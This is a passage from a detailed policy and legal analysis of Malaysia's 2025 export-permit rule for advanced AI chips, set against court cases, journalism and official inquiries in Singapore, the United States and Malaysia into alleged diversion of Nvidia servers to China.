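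Rahmat Lim took the second view. The firm wrote that, on a plain reading, an exporter who neither knows nor has reason to suspect a weapons use does not have to give notice, but that MITI might still insist on it in every case. Baker McKenzie reached much the same view and cited sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work as a case where enforcement was uncertain. Both notes date from the directive's first weeks. Since then, customs has treated the permit as a general requirement. In June 2026, The Star reported that the 72 servers had passed through the airport "without the necessary permits" and did not mention a suspected weapons use.

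A prosecutor could defend the wider reading by arguing that the directive, which is addressed to all exporters and forwarders, has told everyone in the trade that advanced AI chips "may be used in a restricted activity". Being told by the authorities is one of the three triggers in section 12, so on this argument what a particular exporter suspected would not matter. The Act's phrase "will or may" supports this argument, because almost any powerful computer could be used in designing a nuclear weapon.

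But this argument is hard to reconcile with paragraph 3 of the directive, which makes the duty to notify depend on knowledge or reasonable suspicion. That condition would be pointless if the directive itself had already given everyone such knowledge or suspicion. Paragraph 3 also refers to chips "intended or likely" to serve a restricted activity, which is a stricter test than "may". Courts in common-law countries such as Malaysia tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused, and the offence's ten-year maximum sentence would give them good reason to do so.

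The ministry's other explanations do not settle the matter. MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) said that an unlisted item needed a permit if the authorities required one. The current FAQ drops that qualification in one answer, but another answer still says that unlisted products need no permit unless a section 12 trigger applies. Malaysia's notification to the WTO describes the control as a general licensing requirement but justifies it partly by citing a UN resolution on weapons of mass destruction.

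The narrow reading fits the directive's wording better, but MITI evidently wanted the wide one. Adding the chips to the strategic items list would remove the ambiguity, because section 9 requires a permit for listed goods regardless of their use.

### What prosecutors would have to prove in the October case

Prosecutors would need to show that the servers contained chips above the thresholds, which customs should be able to check easily because it has the machines. Prosecutors would also need to show that the accused had failed to notify the Secretariat, and the Secretariat's own records should show whether it was notified.

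It is less clear that the servers had been exported. Officers found them in a warehouse, and the 2010 bill defines export as taking goods out of Malaysia or placing them on an aircraft or other vehicle for that purpose. The 2017 amendments added a presumption of export in certain circumstances, which may apply here. Prosecutors could also rely on the Act's definition of bringing goods "in transit", which is wider than the usual meaning in freight. It covers goods brought into Malaysia to be taken out again on the same aircraft or a different one, even if they are never unloaded. If customs is right that the servers were meant to leave Malaysia, they were in transit under this definition from the moment they landed. The defence might reply that the notification duty in the 2010 bill mentions only exports, and that the directive cannot create a wider offence than the Act.

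The restricted activity would be the hardest part to prove. Unless a court accepts that the directive gave everyone notice, prosecutors must show that the accused knew, or had reason to believe, that there was a weapons connection. The false description suggests that somebody wanted to hide the cargo, but that would not be enough, because a smuggler evading American export controls would have the same motive.

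Customs has not named the buyer, but the buyer's identity could help prosecutors. Restricted activity includes transactions with people engaged in weapons work, so a sale to a nuclear weapons laboratory might qualify even if the laboratory wanted the servers for something unrelated to weapons, such as payroll. If the buyer was on Malaysia's own list of restricted or prohibited end users, section 9 would apply, and prosecutors would not have to prove any suspicion about weapons.

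The lower penalty for acting "without knowledge" does not remove this difficulty. In the bill, that phrase means that the person did not know it was unlawful to move the goods without a permit. Such a person still commits the offence only if the duty to notify applied to them. A warehouse operator who believed the boxes held ordinary components would have a good defence on the narrow reading.

Prosecutors may also be able to use section 9, depending on the server model. Baker McKenzie advises exporters to check whether their goods are already on the strategic items list, since listed goods need a permit whether or not the directive covers them. Entry 4A003 on that list, which the directive's annex refers to, covers computers. The international version of the entry starts at 70 weighted teraflops, a measure of 64-bit arithmetic speed adjusted for processor type. An eight-chip H100 server reaches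 about 245, based on Nvidia's figures. If Malaysia uses the same limit, sending such a server abroad without a permit would break section 9, and prosecutors would not need to mention weapons. Some newer AI chips, such as Nvidia's B300, are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic and would probably fall below the limit. Customs relied on section 12 in June, so it may not have thought section 9 applied to those servers.

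A charge of false declaration would be easier to prove, because prosecutors would only need to compare the form with the contents of the boxes, not establish the chip's TPP, the buyer or the final destination. Section 133 of the Customs Act 1967 punishes untrue declarations, even inadvertent ones, with up to five years in prison, a fine of up to RM500,000, or both. But prosecutors would have to decide which law governed the form, since the Free Zones Act 1990 has its own rules for goods in the zone.

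The defence could still argue that "electronic components" was vague but true. The tariff code on the form might settle this, because complete computers and loose parts have different codes.

The maximum fine would be only about 1 percent of the cargo's value, though prison would remain possible. The charge would apply most directly to whoever signed the form, who may have been an employee of the forwarder. The people who bought the servers and chose the route were outside Malaysia.

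## What court cases in the United States and Singapore show

Malaysian prosecutors may have to prove a link to weapons before they can punish anyone for the October shipment. Since 2025, prosecutors in Singapore and the United States have used other laws to bring several cases over servers or chips that allegedly passed through Southeast Asia with false paperwork. None of these cases concerns the cargo at Kuala Lumpur airport, but to bring them, prosecutors had to describe companies, payments and routes in much more detail than Malaysian customs has given.

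### The Singapore fraud case

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip. Officers carried out raids on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, described the suspected route to reporters the following week, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). He said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to firms in Singapore and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He did not know whether they had stayed there. He thought they might contain Nvidia chips but would not say so with certainty. Ten days later, prosecutors told a court that the transactions were worth US$390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025).

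*Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (Singapore Police Force, 2026) sets out the alleged lies. Alan Wei, Jenny Lim and Aaron Woon were senior officers of three related companies, the Aperia Group. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese builder Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li Ming, a Chinese national, controlled a separate company called Luxuriate Your Life. In November 2023, he allegedly told Supermicro that this company would keep its servers and lease them out, and that he was only an employee.

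Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, as Shanmugam repeated in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026). The main charge is therefore fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors have to show that the accused deceived the suppliers, but not what chips the servers contained, whether an American licence was missing or where the machines ended up. This is probably a lighter burden than Malaysian prosecutors would face under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, but convictions in Singapore could leave the final destination unknown.

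Prosecutors charged Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, in April 2026, and by then the police had investigated 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). In July, prosecutors added money-laundering charges against Wei, Lim and Woon and brought the case's first charges against companies. The largest laundering charge concerns a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million), which Wei, Aperia's former chief executive, allegedly paid for partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds. A police order prevents the disposal of the house but does not seize it, contrary to some press reports. The police seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

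S$38 million is about US$30 million, nearly 8 percent of the US$390 million that prosecutors cited in 2025. If the two figures cover the same deals, buyers were probably paying well above the suppliers' prices. Wei now faces 11 charges, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026). The Edge Singapore reported that he pleaded not guilty on 6 July and that his lawyer called the charges "misconceived".

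A fifth defendant and two more companies came to court in November, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026). The defendant, Shi Bingzhe, was a director of one of the companies, Superphi, and chief operating officer of the other, NJ Global Financial. The companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* dates the transactions to between May 2024 and February 2025. Shi faces 41 charges. The police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

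If Aperia did sell those machines to other companies, it was not their end user, whatever happened to them in Malaysia. The deals in the November charges averaged about 22 servers, so a consignment of 30, like the one at Kuala Lumpur airport, would not have been unusual. At the October seizure's average value, 917 servers would be worth about US$370 million. That is close to the original US$390 million, but prosecutors gave that figure 20 months earlier and may have been counting different machines.

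### Megaspeed and the route beyond Malaysia

Singapore's investigation also covered Megaspeed, a cloud company based there. The Ministry of Home Affairs described that inquiry on 12 November 2026 in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without bringing them into the Singapore market. The police then looked into whether the servers had left Malaysia for another destination, contrary to declarations made in Singapore.

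The declarations were in doubt, so officers needed records from the countries where the servers started and finished their journey. The ministry said Supermicro cooperated only to a limited extent. Singapore raised this with American officials in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but received little information about the company. Shanmugam had said in March 2025 that Singapore was also asking Malaysia for help. The November statement does not mention how Malaysia responded.

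In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role in the company, and barred her from returning to Singapore. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

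On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, and American authorities allege that the company diverted advanced AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Blacklisting is an administrative step that does not require a conviction. The US government may have evidence it has not shared with Singapore, or it may have acted on less evidence than a criminal court would need.

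The Singapore evidence is therefore good evidence that the servers entered Malaysia, but poor evidence of what happened to them afterwards. Singaporean officials have said plainly that the servers went to Malaysia, and Singapore's export records should show it. Many Malaysian data centres buy AI servers lawfully, so a false end user in Singapore does not by itself prove that the servers left Malaysia.

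### The Supermicro indictment

In the largest of these cases, American prosecutors allege a complete route to China but have not publicly said that any of it ran through Malaysia. A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. It names three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who was a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, who was an outside broker.

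The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers in that company's name. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False documents persuaded Supermicro's compliance staff that Company-1 was the end user. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

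Prosecutors allege that at least US$510 million of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and describe the rest of the diverted goods only as "massive quantities". News reports often value the diverted goods at US$2.5 billion, but that is roughly the total value of the servers Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. The April and May shipments took place as the 15 May deadline for complying with the AI Diffusion Rule approached. BIS dropped the rule days before the deadline, but a buyer placing orders in April would have expected to need a licence soon.

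When Supermicro and the US government tried to check on the servers, the defendants allegedly presented thousands of "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas, in warehouses that Company-1 rented. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas. Prosecutors also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it bought.

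If this is true, an inspector would have learned very little from counting boxes and reading labels, but would have discovered the replicas at once by switching on a sample of the machines. At the airport, by contrast, Malaysian customs was dealing with real servers described as parts.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, a week before the airport seizure. He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is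 not a defendant and says its employees deceived it.

The "Southeast Asia" location given for Company-1 could mean Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore or another country in the region. Shanmugam told Singapore's parliament in April 2026 that the United States had not approached his government with information about Singaporean involvement in the case. His statement does not rule out Singapore, nor is it evidence that the company is in Malaysia.

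American prosecutors allege that the scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS tightened its chip rules, and the alleged lies in Singapore began in November. The American date means little, because nobody could have broken the tighter rules before they existed. But the Singapore charges do not depend on American rules, so the timing of the alleged lies may be a sign that buyers turned to intermediaries as soon as buying directly became harder.

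### Prosecutions that name Malaysia

The clearest allegation about Malaysia comes from a much smaller case in California. In August 2025 federal agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two Chinese nationals who ran the company ALX Solutions. They allegedly exported AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without licences between October 2022 and July 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*.

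The complaint relies on three kinds of evidence:

- Export and business records indicate that ALX sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia.
- Those freight companies never paid ALX. Money came instead from firms in Hong Kong and China, including US$1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.
- The defendants' phones contained messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade American law.

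Sending goods to a freight company and having a third party pay are each normal, but together they suggest that the company on the export papers was not the real customer. The messages would show that the defendants chose Malaysia deliberately. Prosecutors have not said how many of the 21 shipments went to Malaysia and how many to Singapore. They also allege that ALX falsely labeled a shipment in December 2024.

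In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against four people living in the United States: Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. According to CyberScoop, prosecutors in Florida allege that the group sent Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between 2023 and 2025. The charges include conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering.

The plea agreement of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty, instead describes Malaysia as a place that money passed through. Through his company, Hao Global, Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for around US$160 million, according to The Wire China. Two Chinese companies supplied the money through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. The route of the money does not show whether the chips went to Malaysia. Lenovo said it had made a standard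 sale within the United States to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances.

### How much the courts have tested

| Case | Accused | Goods | Malaysia's part | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | Five people and six companies | Servers, US$390 million in transactions by the March 2025 figure | Servers went there; onward route unknown | Before the courts; Wei has pleaded not guilty |
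| Supermicro | Liaw, Chang and Sun | Servers, about US$2.5 billion in sales to Company-1 | Not named | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw denies the charges |
| ALX Solutions | Geng and Yang | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Alleged transshipment point | Arrests in August 2025; arraignment set for that September |
| Florida | Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | Nvidia chips | Alleged transshipment point | Charges announced in November 2025 |
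| Hao Global | Hsu | More than 7,000 chips, about US$160 million | Payments passed through it | Guilty plea |

Guilty pleas are the strongest evidence in the table, but they contain little about Malaysia. Sun has admitted to a conspiracy, so the Supermicro scheme very likely existed roughly as prosecutors describe it. But the public charges against him give the intermediary's location only as Southeast Asia. Hsu's plea agreement names Malaysia in connection with the payments. The shipments through Malaysia in the California and Florida cases are allegations at the stages shown.

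Guilty pleas are also limited as evidence, because defendants often plead guilty in the hope of a shorter sentence, and an admission of conspiracy need not confirm every detail in an indictment. Sun's plea does not establish that Liaw is guilty. If Liaw goes to trial, prosecutors will have to prove the case against him separately, and his lawyers will be able to challenge the account of the route in public for the first time.

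The charging documents in the untested cases are still better evidence than an anonymous claim in a newspaper. A US criminal complaint comes with a sworn affidavit, and a grand jury has to approve an indictment. But neither process gives the defence much chance to answer, and both require only probable cause, a far lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### The common pattern and the airport seizures

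The largest case is perhaps a hundred times the size of the smallest, but the alleged methods are much alike. A company with an acceptable address buys or receives the goods, and someone assures the supplier that this company, or another that raises no concern, will use them. The goods then go to a different buyer, sometimes in plain boxes or under a false label. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* finds similar features across five American prosecutions: apparently legitimate companies, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

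Customs' account of the October seizure fits the later part of this pattern, in which cargo is misdescribed and sent onward. But customs has not said who sold the servers, who paid for them, or what the seller believed about the end user.

In most of the court cases, those missing details are the main evidence. Singapore's charges rest on what buyers told suppliers, and the California complaint relies heavily on payments that did not match the shipping papers. Malaysian investigators could look for the same things. The manufacturer should be able to identify its original customer from the servers' serial numbers, and investigators could then compare that customer's end-user statement with the air waybill. If the two documents named different companies, the October case would look much more like those in Singapore.

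No public document ties any of these prosecutions to the syndicate that customs suspects. The Singapore ministry's statement came out two weeks after customs announced the October seizure and does not mention it. The timing does not suggest an obvious link either. American agents had arrested Geng, Yang, Liaw, Sun and the four Florida defendants before June 2026, and the transactions in the Singapore charges ended in February 2025. A connection is possible because some people in these cases remain out of the authorities' reach, such as the six whom Singapore is investigating abroad and the second broker in the Supermicro case. But the similar methods are weak evidence of a connection, since unrelated smugglers would have reason to use them too.

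Malaysia does not appear to have brought any charges of its own over AI chips as of early December 2026. Nearly all the shipments alleged in the older cases took place before Malaysia introduced its directive in July 2025, so most of them probably needed no Malaysian permit, even if they broke American law. The two airport seizures are therefore much better tests of Malaysia's new rule than the American or Singaporean court cases.

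### The cases that never reach court

Prosecutions can show that a method exists, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. Smugglers who succeed do not appear in court records, and those who do may have been unusually careless. Geng and Yang allegedly discussed their route on phones that agents later searched, and cameras filmed Sun with the hair dryer. The Singapore police were acting on a tip, and without it the 917 servers might have passed as ordinary trade in the official figures.

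Prosecutors also need suspects they can reach. The American cases all involve people or companies in the United States, and the Singapore case involves companies registered there. If a builder in Taiwan sold servers to a reseller in Malaysia, which sent them to a buyer in Shenzhen, American export rules would probably cover the sale. But US agents would have difficulty arresting anyone or searching their offices if everyone involved stayed in Asia. Schemes run mainly from Malaysia could therefore be almost entirely missing from the court record.

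This bias would make Malaysia's role look smaller than it is. Publicity may have the opposite effect, because a few huge cases can make the whole region's trade look suspect. The US Department of Justice says shippers commonly use freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia to hide illegal exports to China, but it gives no figures to show how common this is.

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley over servers worth more than US$300 million that allegedly went to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The growing number of prosecutions could mean that smuggling has increased, but it could equally reflect the extra attention investigators have given it since 2025. Cases also take a long time to surface. The first airport seizure came sixteen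 months after the last of Shi's alleged purchases, and he was charged five months later.

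## What reporters and official inquiries found in Malaysia

American prosecutors can rarely reach smugglers who stay in Asia, but reporters can talk to brokers and landlords and buy companies' shipping records. Since 2024 they have published several detailed accounts of Chinese companies getting AI chips, or access to them, through Malaysia. Malaysian officials have looked into some of these claims but have published almost nothing about how they investigated them.

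### A broker and a shell company

In 2024 the technology publication The Information described a US$120 million order from an electric appliance company in eastern China for 300 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. US rules barred the sale, so the company went to a chip broker in Malaysia instead of an authorised Nvidia distributor. The broker arranged for the buyer to set up a Malaysian shell company that hid any link to the Chinese parent.

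Hiding the parent mattered because the American licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Malaysian company with no visible parent would have looked like an ordinary local customer. Much of its paperwork could have been accurate, since the company existed and was buying the servers.

The order was ten times the size of the October 2026 shipment and works out at US$400,000 a server, almost the same as customs' average for that shipment. The similarity suggests that both figures are realistic for eight-chip machines. It is not a sign of a connection, because the prices are from different years and perhaps for different models.

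The Information's account of the order names neither the appliance company nor the broker, and an order does not prove that 300 servers reached China. Malaysian officials could check the account more easily than readers can. If the importer accurately declared the servers when bringing them into Malaysia's domestic market, customs would have a record of a new company, probably with few staff, importing US$120 million of equipment.

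### Hard drives instead of servers

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had used Nvidia chips in Malaysia without moving them. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each, according to a summary in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. They had split up the drives to avoid alarming customs and immigration officers. Their company had rented 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre, where it used the data on the drives to train an AI model. The engineers made the trip in March and planned to bring the resulting models back to China, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), which carries Agence France-Presse copy.

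The company had trained a model at the data centre before, under a rental agreement signed by its Singapore subsidiary. After Singapore began tightening its scrutiny, the Malaysian firm asked its client to register a company in Malaysia. As in The Information's story, the Chinese user had access to the chips through a local company, but this one was a tenant and did not need to own any servers.

The engineers reportedly flew because sending the data online without attracting attention would have taken too long. Tom's Hardware reported that each drive held 80 terabytes, for a total of 4.8 petabytes, which would take about 44 days to send over a dedicated 10-gigabit line. But the largest hard disks on sale in early 2025 held less than 40 terabytes, so 80 terabytes may have been the amount in each suitcase. If so, the same line could have carried everything in three days, and secrecy would explain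 the trip better than speed.

Customs believes the servers it found in October were about to leave Malaysia. The Journal described servers that stayed in the data centre while only training data and finished models crossed the border. A hard drive contains no AI chip, so the engineers would not need a permit under Directive No. 1/2025 to repeat their trip today. The rental was probably lawful under American rules in 2025, but since November 2026 a supplier may need a US licence to provide chips for Chinese customers on this scale.

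The story is therefore weak evidence that Malaysia is a transit hub. It is even slight evidence against this, because a company that could cheaply smuggle 300 servers into China would have had little reason to fly engineers abroad with suitcases. Tom's Hardware mentions that importing the hardware had reportedly become harder. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the two later articles only retell its account, so all three count as one piece of evidence.

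The story is better evidence of Chinese demand for computing power in Malaysia, which is not in much doubt. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, because Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

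### The raid on NationGate

NationGate, an electronics manufacturer with a plant in Penang, is the only company in Southeast Asia that assembles Nvidia's chips into AI servers. On 15 July 2025, the day after Malaysia announced its permit rule, NationGate disclosed that the Malaysian Anti-Corruption Commission had raided one of its subsidiaries. Its shares fell 14 percent that day, according to Lim (2025), in *Malaysia’s AI darling NationGate sees shares tumble after it got raided*. They recovered a little during the week but remained more than 40 percent down for the year.

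The commission was investigating scrap-metal smuggling, although the timing of the raid made it easy to connect with AI chips. NationGate told Fortune that it had never traded scrap metal, was assisting an industry-wide inquiry, and was not involved in any investigation of chip shipments. Lim mentions no charges as of 19 July 2025, and the Malaysian government's November 2026 statements about AI chips do not name the company. The fall in the share price shows how nervous investors were and should not count as evidence of diversion.

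The scrap-metal case is better evidence of how far anyone can trust export declarations. Bernama reported that the suspected syndicates had described scrap as machinery or other metals to avoid a 15 percent export tax, costing the state an estimated RM950 million. If that was all unpaid export tax, about RM6.3 billion of scrap left Malaysia under false descriptions. These findings were preliminary, but that much scrap would be much harder to hide than a few tonnes of servers.

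### The chips that Megaspeed imported

The largest reported discrepancy concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Washington blacklisted in November 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Reporters studied it largely through import records, which specialist companies collect and sell. Other newsrooms can buy the same records and check them, but they can't check an anonymous broker's account this way.

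In October 2025, the New York Times article *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used records from the data company ImportGenius to report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly US$2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company that was already under sanctions for supplying technology to China's military. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely.

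Two months later Bloomberg published a larger count, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records from another company, Big Trade Data. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth US$4.6 billion by November 2025, according to a summary on MEXC. More than half were Blackwell chips, but Nvidia staff who visited Megaspeed's data centres had seen only a few thousand of those. If the records are right, about 60,000 or more Blackwell chips must have been somewhere else.

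The 60,000 chips may have been in warehouses, waiting for space and electricity. But most had arrived more than six months earlier, and at the average import price of about US$34,000 a chip, leaving them idle would have tied up around US$2 billion. Megaspeed had a lawful use for them, since it rented chips to customers such as Alibaba, according to Thairath Online. Import records cannot show where the chips were, because they cover only arrivals. A server re-exported as "computer components" would be hard to recognise even in complete export records.

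In another report in November 2026, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had brought at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about US$787 million, into Malaysia in November 2025, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Nvidia says it had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed five months earlier. A spokesman said the Commerce Department had since let Nvidia send parts and replacement components, but 17,544 chips would be an unusually large number for that purpose. A server builder might have supplied the chips from existing stock.

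### Nvidia's checks and American inspections

In 2025 Nvidia maintained that there was "no evidence of chip diversion". Then in mid-November it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks on Megaspeed had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had also inspected warehouses holding the missing hardware, and that none of it had gone to China. It did not say how many chips it had found.

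Bloomberg's later reporting gives reasons to doubt the count. Nvidia had told US officials how many chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, but its figure was 50,000 too low. It had also told them that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of those operators said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on that discrepancy.

Nvidia's account of the ban is also puzzling. In November 2025, Nvidia said it had asked the US government whether it needed to stop selling to Megaspeed, and that the answer was no. If it had already stopped in June, it had apparently done so voluntarily, while still describing Megaspeed's inventory as sound.

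Nvidia is well placed to trace its own products, but it has a strong commercial interest in finding no diversion, since proof of it would invite tighter controls. It could resolve much of the doubt by publishing how many chips it sold and how many were found at each site, with dates.

The US government has not published such a count either. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) summarized their investigation in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce began looking at Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The following month, its agents interviewed Alice Huang and carried out an end-use check, an inspection to see whether a buyer is using controlled goods as declared. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

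That check took place in Singapore, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Much of the hardware was supposed to be in Malaysia and Indonesia, so agents could learn more from the visit about who ran the company than about where its chips were. Company filings did not make clear who ran it. *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026) reports that they show Alice Huang leaving in November 2023, but the American statement describes her as the chief executive in June 2025.

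Megaspeed says that it cooperated with the US inspections and that a US law firm will make a full inventory of its chips. The US government does not appear to have published the results of any end-use check in Malaysia, of Megaspeed or anyone else.

Accounts also differ on how hard American officials investigated. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, the New York Times reported that Commerce had halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The two departments issued their statement a week later, partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. The accounts may be compatible, because Commerce could have stopped its own work when prosecutors took over.

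### What Malaysia investigated

Malaysia came under pressure before most of these stories appeared. In March 2025 the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship", according to Fortune (2025). He and the digital minister formed a task force. Police opened an investigation in April, and in June the trade ministry, MITI, began checking whether the events the Wall Street Journal had reported broke Malaysian law.

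In an article on the June 2026 seizure, carried by The Standard, Reuters reported that Malaysia had looked into reports that a Chinese company in the country was using Nvidia servers to develop AI, and had "found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced semiconductors". No other result of that inquiry has been published. Reuters did not name the agency responsible or describe its method. It is not public whether officials visited the data centre, counted its servers or compared them with import records.

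MITI's inquiry was also narrow. When the Journal's story appeared, the ministry said that AI servers were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions. A Chinese company could rent 300 servers without any illicit trade in chips, so the official finding is consistent with everything in the Journal's story.

It may even be consistent with some diversion to China, because most shipments of AI servers needed no Malaysian permit before July 2025. Lying to customs was already an offence, but officials looking for violations of Malaysian law would not have counted the lack of a permit for those shipments as one.

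The police investigation appears to be wider. Investigators are examining American allegations that people obtained and diverted AI chips through Malaysia, including whether the country was a transit hub and whether local proxy companies took part, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). MITI leads the work, with help from customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator. Those agencies should be able to trace payments as well as cargo, and much of the evidence in the American case against ALX Solutions came from payments.

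Nineteen months after the investigation began, Home Minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail declined to say whether it had found evidence to support the allegations, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). His remarks were among several that Malaysian officials made about the affair within ten days:

| Date in November 2026 | Speaker | Position |
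|---|---|---|
| 10 | Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani | Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, is not under investigation, because there is no credible evidence or formal foreign request |
| 13 | MITI | It has never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and is checking with customs whether chips have left the country |
| 13 | Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim | There is no indication that Megaspeed moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia, and neither Singapore nor the United States has made a formal request |
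| 14 | Saifuddin | Police have been investigating the American allegations since April 2025 |
| 19 | Deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin | Malaysia will review whether chips brought into or routed through the country were re-exported, and whether that was legal |

Police could have been investigating the general allegations without treating Speedmatrix as a suspect. It is harder to understand why the lack of a formal request mattered, since Malaysia can enforce its own law without one. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore had also asked Malaysia for information in its fraud case, though that request concerned different servers and may have been informal.

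MITI had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that MITI described these visits as regular monitoring of the industry and said nobody should take them as clearance. A visit can confirm that some servers are present, but to find out whether any are missing, officials need to know how many the company imported and where it says each one is. Importing AI chips requires no permit, so MITI would have to get that information from customs or the company.

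### How much a finding of "no evidence" is worth

An inquiry that finds no smuggling is stronger evidence that none occurred if it was likely to detect any. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that smugglers were moving AI chips through Malaysia in 2025, and an inquiry that would not have raised a false alarm finds no such trade. If the inquiry had an 80 percent chance of detecting the trade, the observer should lower the estimate to about 17 percent. If it had only a 10 percent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 47 percent.

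These numbers are invented, but judging by what is public, the 2025 finding is much closer to the weaker case. Officials were looking into a report about a tenant in a data centre, at a time when few chip exports needed a permit. They may have searched more widely than they have disclosed. If so, publishing their method would make the finding more persuasive.

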